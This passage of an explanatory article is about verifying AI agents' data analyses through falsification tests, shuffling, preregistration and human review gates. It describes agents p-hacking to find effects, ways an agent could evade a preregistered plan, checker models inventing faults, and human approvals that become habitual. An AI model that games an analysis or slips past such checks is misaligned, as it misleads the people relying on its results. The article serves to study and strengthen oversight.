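A checker given such an instruction may invent faults. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) varied how much fault-finding they asked for in the prompt, though they did not tell models to refute anything. Five models judged whether short programs met their written requirements. With the simplest prompt, the models only had to answer yes or no. With the longest, they also had to explain any "no" and then fix the program.

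On the largest set of programs, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 36% of the correct ones with the simplest prompt and 88% with the longest. With the longest prompt, it accepted up to 19 fewer faulty programs but wrongly rejected 267 more correct ones. The effect was weaker for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All five models are now old, and the prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, the order that worked badly in Mahmud's tests.

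Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the false rejections by the reason the model gave. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without a testable example. In another 14%, it added a requirement that nobody had stated. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) recommends having the model list the requirements first and then check the code against each one, which makes it less likely to invent any.

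An instruction to refute is therefore most useful when many of the claims are false and objections can be tested. The agents in Agarwal's project produced many false reports, and reviewers could look for evidence in the code. The instruction is riskier when most of the work is sound and the checker can object without evidence. In the clinic, the checker could be told to return either a specific record that the script misclassifies or "none found". Anyone can confirm in seconds that the script counted a record marked "Missed" as attended, but the manager would learn very little from a remark that the sample may be biased.

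The same distinction can determine which objections block a report. If every objection does, an agent may introduce errors by revising a sound analysis until the checker approves it. The software could instead block the report only for faults that someone can reproduce, and attach the other objections for a person to read. This would let some real problems through, such as a badly chosen comparison that no single record can expose. A checker that only looks for errors can also approve several sound analyses with conflicting conclusions, as the AI auditor did in Bertran and colleagues' study.

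## Tests that can show an analysis to be wrong

A falsification point is a test whose result should depend on whether the analysis's conclusion is right, so it provides stronger evidence than the opinion of a reviewer who reads the analysis. Some of these tests are far more useful than others, and a simple ratio measures the difference.

### The worth of a passed test

worth of a pass = P(pass if the claim is true) ÷ P(pass if the claim is false)

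By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the ratio of the pass rate for true claims to the pass rate for false ones. Suppose the clinic's manager is 50% confident that reminders work. If true claims pass a test 95% of the time and false ones 90% of the time, the ratio is 1.06, and a pass raises the manager's confidence to only about 51%. If false claims pass 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.5, and a pass raises it to about 90%. A report that mentions only the pass would make the two tests look equally good.

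A failure also lowers the manager's confidence more with the stronger test, from 50% to 5%, compared with a drop to 33% with the weaker one.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that generative AI has made a convincing report weaker evidence of sound work. Sound work has always tended to look convincing, but unsound work now does too, because developers train models to produce output that people find plausible. Neither polishing a report nor getting a grade from a model given only the report can make up for this, because neither adds information about the world.

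An estimate of the chance that a false claim passes a test has to account for everything that led to the claim, including any search. For example, the agent had fitted its model to the four decomposition temperatures, so the model's close match to them had a likelihood ratio of little more than 1.

### Why long chains can work in mathematics

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents settled a question about fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and had a proof about 88 hours after the first agent started. If a mistake in any one message had been enough to make the whole effort fail, even 99.99% accuracy per message would have left practically no chance of success.

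The model GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and check it. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A wrong proof almost never passes, so a pass is strong evidence that the proof is correct, however many mistakes the agents made along the way. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

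OpenAI's staff helped the agents by moving others from different problems to this one and passing useful ideas between groups. But nobody had to read 2.7 million messages to find out whether the proof was valid.

The kernel checks the proof of a formal statement, but that statement may not be the one the mathematicians meant. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), which presents nearly two million lines of Lean, leaves people to check whether the two match. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that one repository of 3,604 formal statements had needed 511 corrections for such mismatches by October 2026. The kernel can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem.

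Data analysis has no equivalent of the kernel. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) contrasts data analysis with ordinary software, where each failed test rules out a version of the program. Running more analyses on the same data mostly adds plausible explanations.

Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals, and allowed only defensible methods. One agent found that people with more vitamin D had slightly lower depression scores (p = 0.0006), and the other found no association (p = 0.855). Fa and Culjak propose that every claim made with an agent's help should come with the best available attempt to refute it. Agents make such attempts easier, so researchers have less excuse for leaving them out.

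### Conditions set before the data are opened

The agent can set the first test before it opens the file. In the clinic example, it could write down that it will compare all appointments the clinic did not cancel and report no detectable effect unless patients with messages missed significantly fewer. This is preregistration on a small scale. It would have stopped the agent from switching to physiotherapy appointments when the overall comparison showed almost no gap.

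The condition is useful only if there are enough data. If reminders cut missed appointments by two percentage points, the test on 9,600 records would give a significant result about 78% of the time. A non-significant result would then lower the manager's confidence from 50% to about 19%. With 960 records, the test would detect the effect only 14% of the time, and a non-significant result would lower confidence only to about 48%.

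Wehr and colleagues' system writes its plans in the format of a preregistration and calculates how many participants it needs. All three of its studies reported either no relationship or a negligible one, so it can return a disappointing result. However, the second and third studies used data from the first, so the system must have written their plans after those data were collected.

An agent can evade a preregistered condition by making it vague, by looking at the file first, or by writing several plans and reporting one. Storing a dated copy of the plan where the agent can't edit it prevents later changes. Someone still has to compare the plan with the code, since Keane's agent departed from even its best plans.

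Holding out data gives the agent more freedom, because it can explore half of the clinic's records in any way before testing its one chosen finding on the other half. If reminders have no effect, an apparent effect in physiotherapy would pass this test only about 5% of the time, no matter how many departments the agent had tried. But halving the data makes the uncertainty range about 41% wider.

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid most of this drawback in randomised experiments. The agent receives the data in batches and must commit to its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's outcomes. Those outcomes can change only how it analyses later batches. In the clinic, March's results could improve the analysis of April's appointments but not of March's.

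They tested the rule on experiments with no real effect, in which 11 language models had ten rounds to revise their analysis. When the models could keep reusing the same outcomes, they reported a significant effect in 11.1% of experiments. Under the rule, they did so in 6.8%, about the same as the 7.5% for each model's first analysis. The uncertainty ranges were 17% to 19% narrower on average than when the agent set some data aside for its search.

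Held-out data protect against chance patterns, but a systematic error will usually be in both halves of the data. For example, the department that types "Missed" does so throughout the file. The test also fails if the agent can open the held-out half early, or if it keeps checking findings against that half until one passes.

### Testing the code with known answers

Runtime checks such as RADAR reject operations that conflict with the data. The agent can also test whether a script calculates the right thing by running it on simulated data with a known answer. For example, it could simulate 9,600 records in which messages cut missed appointments from 16% to 14%, and check that the script reports a reduction of about two percentage points. On a second set with no effect, the script should report about zero. These tests would expose a script that swaps the two groups or drops the wrong rows.

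Simulated records are often tidier than real ones, which weakens this test. If one model writes both the simulation and the script, it will probably write "missed" in lower case in both, and the script will pass even if it can't handle real records that use "Missed".

A planted fault avoids some of this problem by starting from the real file. Someone copies the file, changes "missed" to "Missed" in one department or duplicates 500 rows, and gives the copy to the pipeline without mentioning the change. Repeating this with 20 different faults gives a direct estimate of how often a faulty analysis passes. Suppose a sound analysis passes 95% of the time. If the pipeline detects 18 of the 20 faults, a sound analysis is 9.5 times as likely to pass as a faulty one. If it detects only three, a sound analysis is about 1.1 times as likely to pass.

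These estimates cover only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. They can also be too favourable, because planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, as they were in Mahmud's chip code.

Blind analysis counters the habit of looking for bugs only after a disappointing result. A separate program randomly renames the two groups A and B and withholds the key until the agent has finished the code. The agent can see that one group's rate of missed appointments is two percentage points lower, but not whether that supports the hypothesis, so it has no reason to check one result more carefully than the other.

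The agent may still guess which group got reminders. If it expects reminders to work, it will assume that the group with fewer missed appointments got them. A safer method is to add a secret number to the estimate and remove it only when the code is final. Renaming the groups also hides only the direction of a gap, so an agent could still pick the department with the largest gap.

### Looking for an effect where there should be none

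A negative control applies the main analysis to an outcome that the treatment should not affect, as *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains. Cancellations by the clinic are one candidate, because they happen for reasons such as a doctor's illness, which a text message to a patient does not affect. The agent would run its comparison on all 10,000 records with "cancelled by the clinic" in place of "missed". If the group that received messages had far fewer cancellations, something would be wrong with the groups or the script.

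The explanation could also be innocent, since the software may skip appointments the clinic has already cancelled, which would leave fewer cancellations among patients with messages.

A flawed analysis can also pass this kind of test. If receptionists had favoured younger patients, cancellations by the clinic would probably look normal, because they do not depend on the patient's age. Missed appointments in the year before reminders began would be a better control for that fault. Careful patients would have missed fewer then as well, so a gap between the groups in that year would show that they already differed.

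A control is also unreliable if the treatment affects it. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) gives an example from a dispute about whether researchers publish more after they start using language models. Critics had assigned researchers false starting dates and found a similar rise in output, which suggested that the original result was an artefact. But real users were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common in the placebo treatment group as expected by chance. Some of the rise in that group may therefore have been a real effect, so the placebo test did not prove that language models had no effect.

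### Shuffling the reminder column

Shuffling can test the whole pipeline at once. A program randomly rearranges the column that records who got a message, so any remaining link with attendance is due to chance. A fresh agent gets the file and the manager's original question, and works through all five stages. Someone runs this whole process 20 times, with a new shuffle each time, and notes whether each run reports an effect.

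When the data contain no real effect, a valid test at the 5% threshold will still report one in 1 run out of 20 on average. Eleven out of 20 would be alarming, because a pipeline with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would report that many or more less than once in a billion sets of 20 runs. The pipeline must then be finding effects in noise more often than the threshold allows.

The manager can also use the count to judge how much to trust the report on the real data. Suppose the pipeline reports an effect 78% of the time when reminders have a two-point effect. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 20, it is about 16 times as likely to report an effect when reminders work as when they don't, so its report raises the manager's confidence from 50% to 94%. With a rate of 11 in 20, it is only 1.4 times as likely, and its report raises that confidence from 50% to 59%. Even if the pipeline never missed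 a real effect, confidence could reach only 65% at the higher false-alarm rate.

Twenty runs give a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. After one false alarm in 20, the true rate could still be as high as 25%, and the report would then raise confidence only to 76%. Ten false alarms in 200 runs would narrow the range to between 2% and 9%. Wehr and colleagues paid $114 per study for computing. At that price, 20 runs would cost about $2,300 and 200 about $23,000.

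Every run on shuffled data has to include the agent's choice of analysis. Kamitani and Shirakawa make the same point about negative controls in general. If someone shuffles the column but reruns only the final script, the test leaves out the search that produced that script. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulations, GPT-6-Luna nearly always led with a false finding, but its scripts would have passed such a test. The replay correction from that study adjusts a single p-value, whereas shuffling measures the false-alarm rate of the whole pipeline.

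Shuffling cannot detect every fault, because it also breaks the link between messages and age. If receptionists had favoured younger patients, the pipeline could pass the test and still produce the wrong conclusion from the real file. The test would also miss the stray capital letter. An agent could also recognise a shuffled file if another column, such as the time of sending, still showed who got a message.

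Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured false alarms in complete agent runs, using simulated rather than shuffled data. Each agent received 700 months of investment returns and eight possible predictors. It had to build a forecast and judge whether that forecast would beat the historical average. In 110 datasets no predictor worked, and in another 80 one predictor had a weak effect.

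The last two columns here apply the ratio to Liu's results:

| | Reported success with no signal | Reported success with a signal | Worth of the report | Confidence, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 2.2 | 69% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 3.5 | 78% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | 1.9 | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% | 7 | 87% |

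The conventional test tried each predictor and corrected for the number of tests. It had an advantage because the data contained exactly the kind of simple relationship it is designed to detect. The agents also gave more false alarms. When Liu relaxed the test to give as many false alarms as each agent, the three commercial agents were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the test at detecting signals.

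Liu then told the commercial agents to report success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no signal at the 5% level, after accounting for every analysis they had tried. False alarms fell to between 0% and 3%. Opus still detected 45% of the real signals, but Terra detected only 15% and Sol 6%. An agent can achieve a low false-alarm rate by rarely reporting anything, so that rate has to be read alongside the share of real effects the agent finds.

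The wording of the request has to stay the same across runs. In a related experiment, Terra reported success in 87% of datasets when told that earlier research had found a real signal, and in 34% when told that a real signal was very unlikely.

### Agents built to refute

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, an agent system built around this kind of testing and named after Karl Popper, who argued that scientific claims must be open to refutation. One agent identifies a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and designs a test of it. A checking model discards tests that are not relevant enough to the hypothesis. A second agent writes and runs the code and returns a p-value.

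The designing agent sees the column names, their descriptions and the results of earlier tests, but none of the raw data. It therefore can't choose a test based on how favourable those data look.

POPPER combines the tests by converting each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. In one published example, the conversion matches this formula:

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

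POPPER multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches a threshold, which is 10 for a false-alarm rate of 10%. If there is no effect, the product has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, so the agent can stop after any test without invalidating the result. This guarantee holds only if each e-value is valid given the data already used, which rules out counting the same evidence twice.

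The example tested whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates an immune signal. The first test gave a p-value of 1, which halved the evidence to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088, which raised it to 2.67. The third returned no p-value, and the fourth gave 0.00047. The final product was 30.8, which implies that the third test also counted as a p-value of 1. POPPER accepted the hypothesis because 30.8 is above the threshold of 10.

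To measure false alarms, the researchers shuffled the columns of their datasets. POPPER, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrongly accepted between 8% and 10% of hypotheses across three benchmarks, and correctly accepted between 58% and 64% of the true ones. It was therefore about 6 to 7 times as likely to accept a true hypothesis as a false one. Without the relevance check, the false alarm rate rose to between 13% and 34%. On one benchmark, nine biologists and biostatisticians took almost ten times as long as POPPER and did about as well, though nine people are too few to rule out a sizeable difference in performance.

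The guarantee depends on the agents doing their tasks correctly. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, false alarms reached 78% on one benchmark. The researchers found that POPPER's failures most often came from misread p-values (36%) and tests that could not properly challenge the hypothesis (28%). Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Each POPPER test checks whether the data reject the null hypothesis of no effect, so a hypothesis that never reaches the threshold is unproven rather than refuted. Fa and Culjak also object that POPPER only reanalyses existing data. It can find a real association and still be wrong about the cause, and testing it on shuffled columns would not reveal this error.

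Later systems separate the agent from the test further. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) describes agents that turn the assumptions behind a causal claim into tests before the analysis begins. One such test would compare the ages of the clinic's two groups.

*Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) let an agent suggest signals for choosing investments but left the decision to a fixed statistical procedure that the agent can't change. The procedure scores each signal only on market results that arrive after the agent has submitted it. When a simple script made the suggestions, the procedure admitted 5 to 11 times fewer substandard signals than three deliberately flawed procedures, and a gap remained when a language model made them instead. The method needs a steady supply of new results, like those from a market, which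 a single file of old appointments can't provide.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration normally works because the data do not exist yet. That protection disappears when a language model supplies the data, for example by labelling a clinic's free-text notes. A researcher can try many prompts on an existing model and then register the one that gives the desired result.

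Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering an analysis before the release of the model it will use. The researcher fixes the prompt, settings and statistical test, and states which future models will qualify. The researcher then runs the analysis that counts on the first qualifying model to be released.

Researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks where they knew the answer. One task was to find AI-written reviews among 100 peer reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. The other was to judge which of two consecutive days in 100 food diaries had fewer calories, which should be the later day about half the time. A combination counted as a successful manipulation if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or choose the later day at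 least 53% of the time.

Most of these manipulations failed on the next model (17 of 23 in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second). In the researchers' own preregistered experiment, six of seven failed. Real effects survived the change of model about as often as they survived a second measurement with the same model.

The food diary results are weaker than they look, because with 100 diaries chance alone could easily produce 53%. Only two of the 44 manipulations reached the 59% needed for significance at the 5% level. On the next model, 27% of the selected combinations crossed the 53% line, hardly better than the figure of about 24% for all valid combinations. Searching in advance therefore gained the researcher almost nothing, which still supports the main idea.

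The median wait for a new model was about ten days. Waiting without registering would not help, since four of the six models released after the researchers' own registration still allowed at least one manipulation. A researcher could also privately register many plans and report only the one that worked. The method cannot protect the clinic's main comparison, because those data come from the booking software and already exist.

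## Where to place human checks

Shuffling cannot reveal that receptionists chose whom to message, but anyone who works at the clinic's front desk would know. Asking a person is sometimes the easiest way to find a fault. But an agent can produce analyses much faster than people can read them, so it matters which stages people check.

### The value of an hour of checking

A check is worth making if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs:

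value of a check = P(error) × P(caught if present) × harm if it survives − cost of checking

Suppose the clinic's manager requests many analyses, and a statistician can check the plan, the code or the summary of each. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Plan | Code | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyses with an error at this stage | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Share of those errors that the check catches | 60% | 50% | 90% |
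| Time per check | 1 hour | 4 hours | 30 minutes |
| Errors caught per 100 analyses | 6 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Errors caught per 100 hours of checking | 6 | 2.5 | 9 |

The code check catches the most errors in total but the fewest per hour. The plan and summary checks together take an hour and a half and catch 10.5 errors per 100 analyses, slightly more than the code check catches in four hours. If each surviving error creates 20 hours of work for the clinic, the code check saves two hours per analysis, half the time it takes. It is worthwhile only if a surviving error creates more than 40 hours of work, which is plausible when the result affects patients' treatment.

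The order changes if an early error spoils every later stage. Suppose each spoiled stage wastes 20 hours. An uncorrected error then wastes 60 hours if it is in the plan, 40 if it is in the code and 20 if it is in the summary. An hour spent checking the plan now saves 3.6 hours, compared with 1.8 for the summary and 1 for the code. The plan check moves from second place to first, and the code check saves only as much time as it takes.

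An agent can easily redo its own work, so this argument is strongest when people have already relied on the mistake. For example, a clinic may have bought messaging software because of it, or used the same faulty data file for three other analyses.

The statistician can also decide how long each check should last. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error and finding it takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Each further minute is worth less, because an error is less likely to be there if nobody has found it yet. The best time to spend is:

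V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Here q is the share of drafts with an error, c is the time lost to an error that escapes, and R is the time needed to repair one that the checker finds. If q is below q†, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so q† is about 0.85%. A checker should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of the model's drafts contain errors, and less than a minute if 1% do.

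In both cases, 0.85% of the drafts are delivered with an error, because the checker stops sooner when the model is more accurate. In this range, a more accurate model saves time but doesn't make the delivered work more accurate, while making the work easier to check does both.

Skipping the check requires evidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. To be 95% confident of that, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

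A checker that underestimates the error rate can lose more time to errors than it saves by skipping checks. Lijo tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker, on briefs that contained figures from company filings. The prompt stated how much time each lookup would take and how much each missed error would waste. Wrong figures appeared in 30% of the drafts. When the prompt gave the true rate, no wrong figure reached a final brief. When it gave a rate of 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Based on the times in the prompt, the model saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of harm. The experiment does not show how people would behave, but a manager who trusts an agent too much has the same incentive to skip the check.

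### Five gates in a medical review system

Lin and Yeh's meta-pipe has ten stages and pauses for human input at five points. A person first defines the question and decides which kinds of study are eligible, then later resolves disagreements about which studies to include, confirms the type of statistical analysis, and judges the quality of the evidence. The description of the system lists interpreting the results as the fifth check, but its table of stages instead lists reviewing flagged items in the extracted data.

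Placing a gate at the start fits the rule, since a mistake in the eligibility criteria affects every later stage. The screening gate is weaker. The same model reads each title and abstract twice, and a person settles only the disagreements, so no one at that gate sees a study that both readings wrongly reject. A person could catch some of these errors by reading a random sample of the studies that both readings rejected.

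Reviewing flagged items has the same weakness, because the flags depend partly on the model's uncalibrated confidence scores. A reviewer may see the items with low scores but miss mistakes that received high ones.

The statistical analysis has no human gate. Established R packages do the calculations, and the manuscript's estimates come directly from their output files. This removes one opportunity for error without taking any human time, although it does not help if the extracted data are wrong. Lin and Yeh have not yet tested whether the human gates make the system more accurate.

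### A physics analysis with a review after every stage

In *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's Codex repeat two published Large Hadron Collider measurements of how often collisions produce a short-lived particle called the J/ψ. Codex studied the earlier papers, selected collisions, fitted statistical models, simulated the detector and estimated the uncertainties. A physicist reviewed its numbers and plots after each of the five stages before letting it continue.

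| Stage | Problem | What exposed or prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studying the papers | The agent could apply one measurement's definitions to the other | Physicists compared its written definitions with the papers |
| Selecting collisions | One public dataset contained only glancing collisions, so a comparison with published results for head-on ones would be invalid | The agent inspected the settings used to prepare the data, as its instructions required |
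| Fitting | One fit left a quantity undetermined and gave too small an uncertainty | An automatic check |
| Fitting | The agent tended to accept fits that had passed numerical tests, even if they described the data poorly | Physicists looked at the plots |
| Estimating uncertainties | An unguided agent could silently set unknown uncertainties to zero | A rule that it must list every source it could not evaluate |

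Several of these safeguards needed little human time. For the glancing collisions, the physicists mainly told the agent to look for restrictions in the data, and the agent did the reading. Looking at the plots took expertise that the agent lacked, even though it could process images.

In the proton collisions, the agent's results averaged 1.000 times the published values across 39 of the 44 intervals, with a typical spread of about 21%. The other five intervals had too little data or no acceptable fit. In the lead collisions, the results averaged 1.158 times the published values. Cui and colleagues did not run the agent without the reviews, so the comparison does not show how much the reviews contributed.

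After finishing, they reviewed the session transcripts and logs and classified 64 errors the agent had made, leaving out routine debugging. They describe this sample as incomplete, and it can include only errors that someone noticed, so it cannot provide the error rates and catch rates that the rule needs. A team could estimate these rates by planting errors and by recording the hours spent and the errors found at each gate.

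*Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* describes another physics team, whose members were more closely involved. The physicists made all the physics decisions themselves and reviewed the agent's output after every round of instructions. This presumably catches errors sooner, but it requires a physicist's attention throughout the analysis.

### What to show the reviewer

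The physicists saw the number of collisions left after each selection step, the fitted curves drawn over the data, and a list of what the agent had not evaluated. A reviewer at the clinic would need similar material:

| Gate | What to show | A fault it could expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | How patients came to get a message, the planned comparison, the cases to exclude and the options the agent rejected | Receptionists chose whom to message |
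| Code | The model formula as the script runs it, row counts after each step, the distinct values in each column and a few excluded records | The attendance column contains both "Missed" and "missed" |
| Summary | The draft beside the results table, with the uncertainty range, every analysis tried and any failed attempts | Physiotherapy was one of six departments tested |

Software should produce the counts and lists directly from the files, because if the agent describes them in its own words, the reviewer is reading another summary. A row count, for example, would have been a clue to the fault in Keane's eye study.

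A polished summary is a poor basis for approval because a reader cannot see what it leaves out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together they found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Human reviewers may notice different things, but they cannot see the deleted information either. Luo and colleagues' AI reviewer also did much better with the logs and code than with the paper alone.

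A summary also hides which other analyses the agent tried. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing assigned viewpoints analysed the same data and reached diverging conclusions. Reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training then judged 40 of the analyses, without knowing that AI had written them. At least two of the three reviewers found no major methodological error in 31 of the 40. The reviewers agreed only weakly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A single reviewer's approval is therefore fairly weak evidence about an analysis, and even a correct approval does not show what else the agent tried.

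### How often people catch errors

The invented catch rates of 50% to 90% may be too high. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of 203 peer reviewers, who caught only about one in three of the ten serious errors they could have found. Of these reviewers, 68% overlooked that the conclusions did not follow from the results. If the clinic's statistician caught only a third of summary errors, the summary check would find 3.3 errors per 100 hours instead of 9, fewer than the plan check would find even without compounding.

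People may do worse still when they check a machine's work. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. In it, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Those physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no errors.

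The size of the effect varies a lot between experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, then saw an AI estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

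*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much stronger effect in an older experiment with 27 radiologists. After ten correct suggestions, they received wrong ones on 12 of the next 40 mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

These percentages are not directly comparable because the pathologists' 7% includes assessments where the AI was right. The pathologists also committed to their own estimate first, which may have protected them. A reviewer at the clinic could likewise write down a plausible rate of missed appointments before opening the results.

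Reviewers probably also catch more errors when they have expertise and a real stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covered 13 studies, nine of which found automation bias. In the other four, experts did tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had little reason to check carefully. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists identified most of a model's invented statements, and the assessments they wrote with its help contained fewer errors overall.

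The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. If the clinic's manager can approve a report with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the manager will probably approve too many.

A cue can direct a reviewer's attention to advice that may be wrong. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases, three of which came with wrong advice from ChatGPT. Those who were shown ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored significantly higher than those who weren't. Three other language models supplied the ratings, so an error that all the models shared could still get a green light,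 and a reviewer might then check it less closely than without the rating.

### Approval by habit

Asking for approval too often can make each approval nearly worthless. Claude Code traditionally asked the user before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone does not show that users were careless.

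A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the vendor Hyrax's August 2026 summary of Anthropic's data, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to support a change to its own product, and spotting a dangerous command is a different task from spotting a statistical error. Still, a check whose success rate fell from 17% to 5% would lose more than two-thirds of its benefit while continuing to interrupt the work.

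Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have had more reason to change a plan, but the difference is also consistent with people reading plans more carefully. A few substantial checks are therefore probably a better use of people's attention than dozens of small ones.

### When checking costs too much

Checking can use up most of the time an agent saves. Lijo recalculated the savings from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. An expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 wrote a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If the expert reviews every draft, the work is at most 3.6 times as fast, even if every draft is perfect. If the expert also redoes every draft that falls short of their own work, which was 61% of them, the work is only 1.12 times as fast. Newer models produce better drafts, but the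 upper limit will barely change unless reviewing becomes quicker.

Skipping the review can take more time overall. Lijo also reanalysed an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those who used the model after a short introduction to prompting took 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60% got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those who worked without it. Using the model saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

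Scientists already report spending much of the time AI saves them on checking its output. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it verifying AI output, which is more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

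Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as experiments and validation. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. An agent that produces more hypotheses does little to help a laboratory that already lacks time to test them.

People already seem to check some AI responses more than others. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied the messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. They asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. The study's figures do not include checks the scientists made outside the chat.

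### Tasks that AI does better than people

A human check can also make the result worse. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested otto-SR, a system that selects studies for medical reviews and extracts their data. Otto-SR kept 96.7% of eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for human researchers, and the two rejected ineligible studies about equally well. Its data extraction was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for the researchers.

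The system then reproduced and updated 12 published reviews, which took two days according to a conference abstract of the same title. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, although some of the extra studies may have been published after those reviews.

Whether a person improves on such a system depends on which of its decisions the person can overturn. Suppose the person and the system miss eligible studies independently, at the rates in the test. If the person has to approve every study the system selects, only about 79% of eligible studies are kept. If the person can only restore studies the system rejected, about 99% are kept, but someone has to read all the rejections, which is most of the work the system was supposed to save.

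In the otto-SR study, two people reviewed every discrepancy between the system's results and the original reviews. This works when an earlier answer exists, but the clinic has none.

Screening and extraction also have fairly clear right answers, unlike choosing a comparison or interpreting a result. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study of 72 student research projects in which agents reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. This suggests that software could do much of the code check. If automatic tests removed half the code errors in the invented case before the statistician looked, the four-hour check would catch only 1.25 errors per 100 hours, assuming the remaining errors were no harder to find. The statistician could then spend those hours checking more plans, which would include asking the receptionists how they chose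 whom to message.
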